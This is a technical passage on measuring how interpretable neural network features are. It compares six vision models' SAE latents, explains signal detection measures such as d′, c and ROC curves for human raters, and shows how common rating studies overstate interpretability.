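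Plausibility, the score for fit, comes from CLIP, a model that turns both images and text into lists of numbers and gives similar lists to an image and a caption that match it. For each of the latent's nine most strongly activating photographs, the researchers cut out a square around the brightest point of the heatmap, covering about a fifth of the picture. The score is the average similarity between the description and the nine squares:

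$$P = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{i=1}^{9}\cos(t, c_i)$$

where t is CLIP's list for the description, c with subscript i is its list for a square, and cos measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. CLIP's similarities between text and images are low even for good matches. Scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35, and descriptions paired with images of other latents averaged 0.19.

The squares help distinguish a precise description from the name of the main object. For one latent, "stingray" and "stingray's bulging eyes" scored the same against the full photographs, but the longer description scored higher against the squares (0.29 versus 0.26).

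Agreement measures how similarly different people describe the same latent. Another outside model compares their descriptions. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) had already used this approach for neurons. Three people each summarised the highlighted regions of a neuron's top images in one sentence, and a language model measured how closely the sentences matched.

Neither score tests whether the description holds beyond the images the participant has just seen. Ana's "striped fabric" for channel 212 would get a high plausibility score because it fits every deck chair, awning and rugby shirt. If Ben and Carla had written the same thing, agreement would be high too, but all three would still wrongly predict that the channel doesn't respond to the zebra.

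Plausibility also depends on which kinds of description CLIP matches well. If it matches object names better than texture words, an accurate "fine diagonal weave" may score below a vague "dog", and models with more object-like latents will have an advantage. Shuffling descriptions among each model's own latents would give a separate baseline for each model and show part of this effect.

The scores may also be biased, because the CLIP model that scored the descriptions was one of the six under test. Colin and colleagues therefore rescored the descriptions with six other image-and-text models. The new scores for individual descriptions correlated with the originals at between about 0.7 and 0.9. The two supervised models came first and second with every scorer, and SigLIP came last even when it was the scorer. The middle of the ranking was less stable. CLIP came third by its own scoring but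 fell below both DINO models when a model called BLIP did the scoring.

Other studies have used human raters instead of a model that scores how well text matches images. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) had online raters look at fifteen images with highlighted patches and vote on whether a phrase described most of them. People can judge unusual descriptions that a model might mishandle, but a lenient rater will accept nearly any description.

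*CoSy* (2024) introduced a way to test a description of a unit on the network itself. An image generator makes pictures from the description, and the researcher compares the unit's activations on these pictures with its activations on ordinary photographs. *LINE* (2026) describes the two scores that CoSy uses. One is the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a generated picture activates the unit more than a random photograph does. The other is the difference between the average activations on the two sets of images, divided by the standard deviation for the photographs.

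CoSy replaces the outside scorer with the network's own activations, but it relies on an image generator to illustrate the description. It should catch descriptions that are too broad, since pictures of "stripes" would include pinstripes, which leave channel 212 inactive. It would miss Ana's mistake, because pictures of striped fabric do activate the channel. To catch a description that is too narrow, researchers need images that activate the channel but don't fit the description.

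### Six vision models compared

Colin and colleagues compared two supervised models, which learned from labelled photographs, with four foundation models, which learned from large image collections for use in many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP from images with captions. All the models are about the same size except ViT-S, one of the supervised models. The researchers recruited about 440 people online and analysed roughly 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed the quality checks. They tested many latents a few times each, rather than fewer latents many times, because a pilot study had supported this design.

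| Model | Click score, RISE | Click score, HSIC | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (supervised) | 80.3 | 69.2 | 0.274 | 0.493 |
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86.0 | 73.8 | 0.273 | 0.519 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 | 0.259 | 0.433 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 | 0.260 | 0.458 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 | 0.266 | 0.440 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 | 0.253 | 0.443 |

The scores are medians, with click scores multiplied by 100. ViT-B beat all four foundation models on every measure. DINOv2 and SigLIP did clearly worse on clicks whichever heatmap was used to score them. The evidence that DINOv3 and CLIP did worse is weaker because, with the HSIC heatmap, ViT-B's lead over them shrank from more than 6 points to less than 2, and ViT-S fell below both.

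The researchers also checked whether the differences came from the SAEs rather than the models. They trained a second SAE on each model and found that between 50% and 84% of latents had a close match in it. When they counted only those latents, the click scores changed by at most 3.3 points and the two supervised models still scored highest. Differences in how accurately the SAEs reconstructed the activations didn't explain the ranking either.

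The study may have favoured the supervised models because it selected latents for their importance in classifying labelled photographs, the task these models had learned. Latents that matter for other tasks, such as matching a caption or judging depth, might give a different ranking.

Across the six models, click scores correlated with plausibility (r = 0.84) and agreement (r = 0.82). Colin and colleagues conclude that the tasks measure one stable property and that either might be enough in future. However, the tasks use the same explanations, and both the click score and plausibility rely on RISE heatmaps, so some of the correlation could come from the shared method.

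### What goes with a high score

The best predictor of a model's scores was locality, meaning how far a latent's heatmap is concentrated in a small area. Colin and colleagues measured it with the Hoyer index,

$$H(x) = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \|x\|_1/\|x\|_2}{\sqrt{n}-1}$$

where n is the number of pixels, ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the heatmap's values, and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. H is 0 if all pixels are equal and 1 if a single pixel has all the activation. Locality correlated at 0.91 with click scores, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. This makes sense, since a small bright region shows people where to look, while a diffuse one leaves them guessing what the regions have in common. However, locality comes from the same RISE heatmaps as the answer key and the squares, so the measurements are not independent.

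The correlations with task performance, none of them significant, were as follows:

| Task | Click score | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying ImageNet photographs | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Labelling the regions of a scene | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
| Grouping the parts of an object | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.12 |

With six points, a correlation must be above about 0.81 or below about −0.81 to be significant, and the 95% confidence interval for −0.48 is about −0.93 to 0.54. Colin and colleagues infer that performance and interpretability are largely unrelated, but the results are also compatible with a strong trade-off or a moderate benefit. Even the correlation between locality and click scores has a wide interval, from about 0.38 to 0.99.

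The paper also labels these as Spearman correlations, which compare rankings. With six models and no ties, a Spearman correlation can take only certain values, such as 0.83, 0.89, 0.94 and 1, so 0.91 and 0.99 must be something else, probably Pearson correlations. *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, which part of the same team (Colin, Oliver and Serre) presented at a neuroscience conference in 2026, supports this. It gives some of the same figures as r, the usual symbol for a Pearson correlation.

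The conference paper covers only the click task, with 228 participants. Its scores and test statistic match those of the larger paper, so it evidently reports the same data and is not a replication. It also gives 50% as the chance level. It mainly examines whether models have more understandable features when they judge similarity as people do. When the task was to pick the odd one out of three pictures of very different things, models that agreed more with people had higher click scores (r = 0.84, p = 0.04). For fine visual differences, the correlation was −0.41 and not significant. The first result depends on the type of correlation, since a rank correlation computed from the figures in the conference paper is only 0.60 and not significant.

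Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), in *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?*, ran the click task on DINOv2, DINOv3 and a version of DINOv2 that other researchers had fine-tuned on human judgements of fine visual similarity. With 119 participants, the median score was 71.2 for the original DINOv2 and 86.8 for the fine-tuned version. Comparing two versions of one model gives better evidence than a correlation across six different models, and it suggests that training on fine similarity helps, even though agreement with people on fine similarity didn't predict the six models' scores. Those models all agreed with people on 83% to 88% of the fine comparisons, so there was little variation to relate to their scores, while the fine-tuned version agreed on 95.5%.

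The workshop paper's analysis accounted for variation between participants and between photographs, and found no significant difference between DINOv2 and DINOv3, whose medians were 7 points apart. The six-model study reported tests that don't account for this variation, so its gaps of similar size are less certain than they appear from their p-values.

In this one case, fine-tuning made features easier to find and more localised, which fits the correlation with locality, but the model's ImageNet accuracy fell from 84% to 77%.

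## Separating sensitivity from response bias

Participants in a click task know that the feature appears somewhere in the photograph, and participants in a forced choice know that one of the two queries activates the unit. Outside an experiment, people rarely have such a hint. They see one input and must decide whether it activates the unit. The yes/no task tests this judgment directly. After studying the reference examples, the participant sees queries one at a time and answers yes or no to each. Some of the queries activate the unit and some don't. Ana, Ben and Carla did this task for channel 212, with four queries.

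However, a habit of saying yes or no now affects the score. A participant who says yes to every photograph will catch all the activating ones. Always saying no is just as misleading. *GeoContext* (2026), which tests whether AI models wrongly confirm claims about a location, points out that a model that always says no makes no mistakes on false claims, even though it can't tell them from true ones.

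### Evidence and a cutoff

Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1950s, separates the ability to discriminate from a tendency to favor one answer. In *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) describe how this distinction helped explain why radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. One reason was that some radiologists needed less evidence than others to call an image abnormal.

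The theory assumes that each query gives the participant an amount of evidence that a single number can represent. For channel 212, this might be how well a photograph seems to match the awnings and deck chairs. Photographs that activate the channel provide more evidence on average, but the amount varies. A small awning at the edge of a street scene provides little. A pinstripe suit can provide a good deal even though it doesn't activate the channel. Over many queries, the evidence forms two overlapping bell curves, with the curve for activating photographs further to the right. The participant says yes whenever the evidence exceeds a cutoff called the criterion.

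The hit rate H is the share of the activating curve above the cutoff, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of the non-activating curve above it. Lowering the cutoff raises both rates. To get more hits without more false alarms, a participant needs better evidence, which means less overlap between the curves.

The two rates are enough to work out how far apart the curves are. Suppose both are normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, the non-activating curve has its mean at 0, and the activating curve has its mean at d′. Let k be the cutoff, and let z convert a share into a position on the normal curve, so that z(50%) = 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Then z(F) = −k and z(H) = d′ − k. Subtracting one from the other removes k and leaves the sensitivity, d′. The distance from the midpoint between the curves to the cutoff gives the response bias, c:

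$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[z(H) + z(F)\big]$$

A d′ of 0 means the participant can't tell activating from non-activating inputs. A negative c indicates a tendency to say yes, and a positive c a tendency to say no. Conventions for c differ, so it helps to check the formula before comparing studies. Stanislaw and Todorov mention that some researchers omit the minus sign, which reverses the meaning of positive and negative values. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* measures c from the mean of the non-activating curve rather than from the midpoint between the two curves' means.

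### Three raters

Suppose three raters judge the same queries, half of which activate the unit.

| Rater | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 40% | 75% | 1.53 | −0.51 |
| B | 60% | 10% | 75% | 1.53 | +0.51 |
| C | 90% | 80% | 55% | 0.44 | −1.06 |

For A, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.40) is −0.25, so d′ is 1.28 + 0.25 = 1.53. B has the same d′ with the opposite bias. A and B distinguish activating from non-activating inputs equally well, but A says yes on weaker evidence. C says yes to almost everything and discriminates poorly.

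If the researcher had shown only activating inputs, A and C would both have scored 90%, and B would have looked worst. According to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), showing raters only such inputs is perhaps the most common way to evaluate explanations of neurons.

A and B have the same accuracy only because their biases are equally strong. A rater with the same d′ and no bias would have a hit rate of 78% and a false-alarm rate of 22%, and so would be right 78% of the time. With the same d′ and a c of −1.5, a rater would be right only 61% of the time. Equally sensitive raters can therefore differ widely in accuracy on a yes/no task.

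Whether A or B is more useful depends on how common activating inputs are. Suppose a latent is active on 1% of inputs, and the raters judge 10,000 of them. A says yes to 90 of the 100 activating inputs and 3,960 of the others, so only about 2% of A's yeses are correct. B says yes to 60 activating inputs and 990 others, so about 6% are correct. Raters with a d′ of 1.53 can score respectably in an experiment but still be poor at identifying rare activations.

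Landy explains that the best cutoff depends on how common signals are and how bad each kind of mistake is. When half the queries activate the unit and both mistakes are equally bad, the best c is 0. When only 1% do, the best c for a rater with A's sensitivity is about 3, which would have the rater say yes to about 1% of activating inputs. People usually move their cutoff in the right direction but not far enough. Researchers should therefore tell participants what share of the queries activate the unit, and shouldn't compare c between studies where that share differs.

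### Perfect scores

Ben judged all four of his queries correctly, so his hit rate was 100% and his false-alarm rate was 0%. The formula then gives an infinite d′, because the tails of a normal curve never end, but four correct answers don't show that his sensitivity is infinite.

Stanislaw and Todorov describe several remedies for hit or false-alarm rates of 0 or 1. The log-linear correction adds 0.5 to the numbers of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the numbers of activating and non-activating queries. Its advocates apply it to every rater, even those with no extreme rates. A more common method changes only the extreme rates, replacing 0 with 0.5/n and 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of queries of that kind. This replacement gives biased estimates of d′ and may work less well than the log-linear correction.

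With the log-linear correction, Ben's hit rate becomes 2.5/3 and his false-alarm rate 0.5/3, which gives a d′ of 1.93. If he had answered 50 activating and 50 non-activating queries perfectly, the same correction would give 4.67. For a perfect score, d′ depends largely on the number of trials. Several perfect scores in a study are a sign that the queries are too easy, and no correction can recover the differences between those raters.

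The choice of correction can make a big difference to d′ and c. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), the AI model Claude Fable 5 correctly identified every AI-generated portrait. Capping its hit rate just below 100% gave a d′ of 5.50 and a c of −2.00, whereas the log-linear correction gave 3.41 and −0.97. For models further from a perfect score, the correction changed d′ by at most 0.07.

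Another way to avoid extreme rates is to pool the answers of several raters before calculating d′. Stanislaw and Todorov recommend this only for raters with similar sensitivity and bias. Pooling A and B, for instance, understates their sensitivity. Each has a d′ of 1.53, but together they have 75% hits and 25% false alarms, which gives a d′ of 1.35.

### Confidence ratings and the ROC curve

A yes or no reveals the participant's behaviour at only one cutoff. Confidence ratings reveal it at several. Suppose that rater A judges 100 activating and 100 non-activating inputs on a four-point scale:

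| Does it activate the unit? | Activating inputs | Non-activating inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Sure it does | 60 | 10 |
| It probably does | 30 | 30 |
| It probably doesn't | 9 | 40 |
| Sure it doesn't | 1 | 20 |

If the researcher counts only "sure it does" as a yes, A has a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the same as B. Counting "it probably does" as well gives A's usual 90% and 40%. Counting everything except "sure it doesn't" gives 99% and 80%. A graph of the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible cutoff is called a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A and B lie on the same curve, and C lies well below it.

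The area under the curve measures sensitivity without depending on any one cutoff. It is 0.5 for someone who can't discriminate at all and 1 for someone who discriminates perfectly. Joining A's points with straight lines gives an area of 0.83. A smooth curve that assumes normal distributions gives 0.86, and Stanislaw and Todorov prefer the smooth curve because straight lines generally underestimate the area. The area equals the proportion of two-alternative forced-choice trials that the rater would get right, so A should choose the activating query 86% of the time.

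Researchers can also use the shape of the curve to test signal detection theory itself. Landy describes models in which the participant is always in one of two states, "detect" or "no-detect", much as the usual correction for guessing assumes. These models predict a curve made of straight segments, whereas signal detection theory predicts a smooth one. Researchers who collect confidence ratings can check which shape fits their data better before deciding how to correct their scores.

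### Checking the assumptions

The formula for d′ assumes that the evidence is normally distributed with equal variance for activating and non-activating inputs. Both assumptions are doubtful for learned features. If a unit responds to awnings, its activating inputs may range from an awning that fills the frame to a thin strip of one in the background, so their evidence may vary more than that of non-activating inputs. And if a unit responds to cats and cars but the reference examples show only cats, the distribution of evidence for activating inputs may have two peaks, with cars giving much weaker evidence than cats.

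d′ can depend on the rater's cutoff when the evidence varies more for one kind of input than for the other. Suppose the evidence from non-activating inputs has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while the evidence from activating inputs has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. A rater who says yes to anything above 0 has a hit rate of 84%, a false-alarm rate of 50% and a d′ of 1. A rater who says yes only above 2 has a hit rate of 50%, a false-alarm rate of 2.3% and a d′ of 2. The second rater appears twice as sensitive, although both have the same evidence.

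A single pair of hit and false-alarm rates can't reveal this problem, but confidence ratings can. The researcher converts every hit rate and false-alarm rate with z and plots the results. If both distributions are normal, the points lie on a straight line whose slope is

$$\text{slope} = \frac{\text{standard deviation for non-activating inputs}}{\text{standard deviation for activating inputs}}$$

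A slope near 1 supports equal variation, and Stanislaw and Todorov recommend testing whether its logarithm differs from 0. In the example above, the slope is 0.5. Points that bend away from a straight line suggest that the evidence isn't normally distributed, though the three points from a four-point scale are too few to judge this well. Landy warns against fitting the line by ordinary regression, because both rates contain random error, and suggests maximum likelihood instead.

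When the slope isn't 1, the area under the smooth ROC curve is a better measure than d′:

$$A_z = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\text{intercept}}{\sqrt{1+\text{slope}^2}}\right)$$

Φ is the inverse of z and turns a position on the normal curve back into a share. The line in the example has an intercept of 1, so the area is 0.81 for both raters.

### Weak activations and near misses

A yes/no test can include activating queries of several strengths. Landy describes the equivalent experiment in vision, where a faint target appears at different levels of contrast. Each level has its own hit rate, but all share one false-alarm rate, because the trials without a target are the same. For channel 212, the results might look like this:

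| Activating query | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among the strongest | 95% | 20% | 2.49 |
| 99th percentile | 70% | 20% | 1.37 |
| 95th percentile | 40% | 20% | 0.59 |

These invented figures describe someone who understands the channel's strongest responses but misses most of the moderate ones. A participant who sees the queries in random order can't set a different cutoff for each strength without first knowing the strength. The researcher should therefore report the cutoff once, as −z(F), which is 0.84 here. The value of c would differ from row to row only because the midpoint between the curves moves.

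*GeoContext* does the reverse and calculates a separate false-alarm rate for each distance between the true location and a decoy. In a test of features, the decoys could be non-activating inputs that vary in how closely they resemble the reference examples. If a participant rejects bowls of soup but accepts pinstripe suits, their idea of channel 212 is too broad. An average false-alarm rate over all the decoys would hide this if most were bowls of soup.

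### Two explanations for a shift in c

Witt, Taylor and colleagues warn in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases* that a negative c can come from perception as well as from carelessness or eagerness to please. Their example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer when the tails at its ends point outwards than when they point inwards.

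The researchers simulated ten observers who had to call lines of 5 cm and 7 cm short or long. The tails changed how long the lines looked, while the observers' cutoff stayed at 6 cm. The illusion still changed c, but not d′. Simulating a change in the observers' cutoff instead gave similar results. This is because c measures the position of the cutoff relative to the two curves, so moving both curves to the right has the same effect as moving the cutoff to the left.

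The same thing could happen in a comparison of reference examples. Suppose one group studies photographs that activate channel 212 and another studies vivid synthetic stripes. The synthetic images might make every later photograph look more striped, including those that don't activate the channel. The second group would then say yes more often and have a lower c, even if it demanded as much evidence as the first.

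Witt and colleagues add that c can be interpreted as a decision habit when the manipulation affects only trials that contain a signal, as when the other trials are blank. This exception is of little use here because the non-activating inputs are also photographs or texts. In other cases, they recommend additional evidence, such as indirect measures or designs that reduce the influence of decision habits.

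The ambiguity matters for correcting the mistake, although it doesn't affect d′ and the participant predicts too many activations either way. Warning participants about false alarms may be enough if they say yes too readily, but if the references have distorted what they see, the references need to change.

### Converting forced-choice scores

In a two-alternative forced choice, the participant compares the evidence from two queries and picks the larger. The difference between them has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, since both queries contribute variation. The participant is right whenever this difference favours the activating query, so the proportion correct is p = Φ(d′/√2), and

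$$d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(p)$$

Borowski and colleagues' participants were right in 92% of trials with photographs and 82% with synthetic images, which correspond to d′ values of 1.99 and 1.29. An unbiased person with the same sensitivities would score 84% and 74% in a yes/no task. Forced-choice scores are higher because the second query provides extra information, so they aren't comparable with yes/no accuracies until the researcher converts them.

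Converting an average accuracy to d′ can also give a misleading result. If half the units in a study had 99% accuracy and the other half 65%, the average would be 82%, which converts to a d′ of 1.29. But the average of the two groups' d′ values is 1.92. Conversion therefore works best for individual raters and units with enough trials, and a d′ calculated from a group average is only approximate.

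Researchers often describe the forced choice as free of bias but, as Landy notes, participants can still prefer one of the two options, such as the one on the left. Suppose someone is right 95% of the time when the activating query is on the left, but 69% of the time when it is on the right. The overall accuracy is 82%, and the simple formula gives 1.29. To allow for the preference, the researcher treats "left" as a yes. The hit rate is then 95% and the false-alarm rate is 31%, and

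$$d' = \frac{z(H) - z(F)}{\sqrt{2}} = \frac{1.64 + 0.50}{1.41} = 1.51$$

Side bias makes people look less sensitive than they are. Placing the activating query on each side equally often prevents the bias from favouring either answer, but the test still underestimates their sensitivity. Studies should report accuracy for each side.

Converting a score to d′ doesn't remove the effect of shortcuts, because a participant who rules out the wrong query is also discriminating. In the nine-model comparison, the published scores of ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 (83% and 80%) correspond to a d′ of 1.35 and 1.19. Colin and colleagues' baselines for elimination (60.0% and 53.6%) correspond to 0.36 and 0.13. Subtracting these leaves 0.99 for ResNet-50 and 1.06 for ViT-B/32. But if elimination and understanding provide independent evidence and people combine them optimally, the squares of their d′ values add.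 Subtracting the squares and taking the square root gives 1.30 and 1.18, which puts ResNet-50 ahead instead. So we can't tell from d′ which model people understand better.

### Converting intruder scores

The forced-choice formula extends to more than two options. If there are m options and the participant picks the one with the most evidence, then

$$p = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \varphi(x-d')\,\Phi(x)^{m-1}\,dx$$

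where φ is the height of the normal curve. The integral adds up, over every possible amount of evidence x from the correct option, the probability that all the others fall below it. Hacker and Ratcliff (1979), in *A revised table of d' for M-alternative forced choice*, give the usual table for converting between p and d′. By this formula, 65% correct with five options, the score of Paulo and Belrose's raters, corresponds to a d′ of about 1.5.

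The usual formula for d′ assumes that participants know what they are looking for, but in an intruder task they often don't. Someone who already knows that a latent responds to units of measurement can look for the text that lacks one, while someone new to the latent has to work out from the same five texts both what four of them share and which one differs. With less information, the second person scores lower at the same sensitivity, so the formula underestimates their d′.

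The alternative is an odd-one-out model. With three options, the participant finds the two that seem most alike and chooses the third, whether it has more or less of the quality being tested. In worked examples from Bi and Kuesten's *Thurstonian scaling for sensory discrimination methods*, a d′ of about 1 corresponds to 76% correct with two options and 64% with three when the participant knows what to look for. In a three-option odd-one-out task, the same d′ corresponds to only 42% correct, when guessing would give 33%.

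Frijters (1980), in *Three-stimulus procedures in olfactory psychophysics*, tested both models on the same people. On each trial, eighteen participants smelled three strips of scented paper, two with the same concentration and one with another. In some sessions they looked for the odd strip, and in others for the strongest or weakest. For the largest reduction in concentration, two groups found the odd strip 54% and 57% of the time. When asked for the strongest or the weakest, participants were right 80% and 91% of the time. But after Frijters converted each score to d′ with the model for its own task, the relation between d′ and concentration did not differ significantly between the tasks. Using the wrong model would have given very different results, because 53.7% correct corresponds to a d′ of 1.66 for finding the odd strip but only 0.68 for finding the weakest.

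*A table of d′ for M-alternative odd-man-out forced-choice procedures* (Craven, 1992) covers intruder tasks with 3 to 32 options and suits participants who are new to a latent. Paulo and Belrose's raters could get to know each latent over several trials, so their true d′ probably lies between the values from the two models. Even the lower value, 1.5, exceeds the 1.19 that corresponds to 80% in the nine-model vision study. The usual correction for guessing put the vision participants slightly ahead, so the comparison depends on which theory of guessing is right.

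The odd-one-out model is also hard to apply to texts. Frijters' version requires the stimuli to differ only in the strength of a single quality, but five snippets of text also differ in topic, tone and length. It also matters which rule participants use to pick the odd one out. *The optimum decision rules for the oddity task* (Versfeld, Dai and Green, 1996) shows that the common rule is best when the observations within a trial are highly correlated, and that a different rule is best when they are independent. A study that changes the latent on every trial is probably closer to the correlated case, because the activating texts share a theme that changes from trial to trial. The paper also proposes an experiment to find out which rule a person uses.

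People may not follow either rule. *Some Memories are Odder than Others* reports that, in memory tests, a new item stands out more among familiar ones than a familiar item does among new ones, which violates the known decision rules. Paulo and Belrose's AI judge showed a similar asymmetry between strongly and weakly activating texts. An odd-one-out model can't explain this asymmetry if it assumes that only the distance between texts matters and that all texts vary equally.

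*Estimating measures of latent variables from m-alternative forced choice responses* avoids the problem by treating oddness as the evidence, as if the participant had a separate detector at each location for whether the image there is the odd one out. The researcher can then calculate d′ without describing how people find the odd image. But this d′ measures how clearly the odd image stands out, and it isn't comparable with the d′ from a yes/no task about the same unit.

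Participants can also favour certain positions. When Frijters presented three identical scented strips and asked for the odd one, people chose the first 47 times out of 108 and the middle one 26 times. Frijters attributed this to the nose adapting to the smell, which has no obvious counterpart in reading, but readers may still favour some positions. A few trials with five activating texts and no intruder would show whether they do.

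Given these problems, intruder studies should still report accuracy, alongside the chance level, as their main result. Researchers can usefully add a d′ value if they state which model they used to calculate it.

### Use in studies of learned features

Few if any studies of how well people understand learned features report d′ or c. They usually report accuracy, as Jedryszek and Crook do for their AI judge. Reporting only accuracy is reasonable for a two-option forced choice, where accuracy measures sensitivity if side bias is small. Leaving out d′ and c is a more serious omission when people judge inputs one at a time.

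Neighbouring fields already use both measures. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) made them the main outcomes of an experiment in which 290 participants had to detect themes with different kinds of AI help, including recommendations with and without explanations. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies them to language models that must decide when to act, where a hit means acting when the model should and a false alarm means acting when it should not.

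*Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) proposes judging recommender systems' explanations with A′ and B″, alternatives to d′ and c that don't assume normal distributions. Raters A and B would both have an A′ of 0.85, and C would have 0.65. Stanislaw and Todorov describe A′ as controversial and generally prefer the area under a smooth ROC curve when confidence ratings are available.

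Borowski and colleagues collected a confidence rating with each choice. Together, the choices and ratings form a six-point scale from "very confident it's the left one" to "very confident it's the right one", which would be enough to plot an ROC curve and measure side bias without any new participants. For a new yes/no study, the essential data are each rater's numbers of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections for every unit. Anyone can then calculate d′ and c, try a different correction for perfect scores, or check whether a high hit rate comes from a rater like A or one like C.

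## How rating studies make features look more interpretable than they are

Calculating d′ requires answers about inputs that don't activate the unit, which most rating studies don't collect. Raters usually see the few inputs that activate a unit most strongly, often next to a written explanation, and score how well the two match. Researchers then treat the average score as evidence that the unit is interpretable or that the explanation is good.

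Ana's label "striped fabric" would get the highest rating for channel 212 in such a study, and nobody would learn from the ratings that the channel also responds to zebras.

### Patterns that depend on the dataset

The strongest activations can suggest a clear pattern that disappears in other data. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied a language model that turns each sentence into a list of 768 numbers. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the most strongly activating questions from the website Quora were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, the top sentences described events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. A rater who saw only one of these sets would have found a convincing explanation for the neuron and missed the other two patterns.

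To find out how common this is, the team read sets of ten sentences and noted any pattern they saw. Each set contained the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron, the sentences that most strongly activated a random direction in BERT's activation space, or random sentences. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which dataset it came from but not whether its sentences were strongly activating or random.

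| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Raters found random directions as interpretable as neurons. A pattern in the sentences that most activate a neuron is therefore weak evidence that the neuron has a special role, because an arbitrary direction in the same space would usually show a pattern too.

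The last row shows the risk of relying on a single rater. Annotators saw a pattern in random sentences in 19 of 58 individual judgements (33%). Some also found patterns much more readily than others. The number of patterns per direction ranged from 0.56 for one annotator to 1.6 for another, who often saw more than one in the same set.

Across four datasets, Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. They attribute this mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Sentences about similar things lie close together, and each dataset occupies its own region of the space. The sentences farthest along any direction are therefore often neighbours that resemble each other whatever the direction represents. Some directions did have a consistent meaning, since the frequency of certain words rose or fell steadily along them in all four datasets. But the top ten sentences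 are a poor way to find such directions, because sentences usually have several things in common.

BERT is an old model, and the study tested neurons and random directions rather than SAE latents, so the figure of 2.5 may not apply to latents. Researchers can still apply the remedy to any unit by drawing the examples from several datasets and checking that an explanation based on one dataset holds in the others.

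Examples should also cover weaker activations, which may reveal that a unit is polysemantic. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) divided each unit's activation range into 11 equal intervals, sampled from all of them, and had a rater score how well each interval fitted one overall explanation. Even for SAE latents, the stronger intervals fitted the explanation better than the weaker ones. Weak activations are usually much more common than strong ones, so sampling from equal intervals still overrepresents strong activations compared with ordinary text.

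### Explanations that are too broad

Sampling the whole range of activations still leaves out inputs that fit the explanation but don't activate the unit. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that the usual study measures only recall, the share of strongly activating inputs that fit the explanation. The explanation "an object" has perfect recall for channel 212. A rater might mark it down for being vague, but the nine photographs can't show that "stripes" is also too broad because it covers pinstripes, which don't activate the channel.

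The same team's earlier paper, *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, includes two checks for any measure of this kind. One removes some of the correct labels for a concept, and the other adds labels to inputs that don't contain it. A good measure should give a lower score in both cases. Recall fails the second check. Adding labels can't lower it, because every input that already fitted the concept still does.

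Oikarinen and colleagues use the correlation between the concept and the unit's activation over all inputs:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{(a_i-\mu_a)(c_i-\mu_c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}$$

Here aᵢ is the unit's activation for image i, c is 1 if the image contains the concept and 0 if it doesn't, and μ and σ are the means and standard deviations of a and c. The correlation is lower if strongly activating images lack the concept or if images with the concept don't activate the unit.

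Raters see a phrase such as "ground beetle" with 15 images and select the images it describes. They never learn which images activate the unit, so they can't interpret the phrase loosely to make it fit those images.

Labelling every image in a set of 50,000 would cost about $600 per explanation, with three raters per image at $0.004 per answer. A small random sample is cheap, but most concepts are rare. If one image in 100 shows a ground beetle, a random sample of 90 images has a 40% chance of containing none.

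Oikarinen and colleagues solve this with importance sampling, which means choosing the most informative images more often and then correcting for the uneven choice. They first estimate which images contain the concept with the image-and-text model SigLIP. The probability of choosing an image is then roughly proportional to

$$q_i \propto \left|\,\bar a_i\,\bar c_i^{\,\text{SigLIP}}\right|$$

where the bars mean that each value is expressed as a number of standard deviations from its mean. To correct the result, they multiply each image's contribution by its probability under random sampling divided by its actual probability. An image that is 50 times as likely to appear counts one-fiftieth as much.

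In tests where the true correlation was known, this method was as accurate as random sampling while using about one-thirtieth as many labels. Researchers without a model to estimate the concept can choose images by the square of their activation, which also greatly reduces the number of labels needed, though by less.

### Similar texts that leave a latent inactive

A latent's examples can also look consistent even when the latent fails to activate on many new inputs of the same kind. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for this without written explanations. They gave a language model 15 texts that activated a latent, asked it to write ten similar texts, and measured the share of new texts that activated the latent. They call this share the latent's sensitivity, which is a different measure from a rater's d′.

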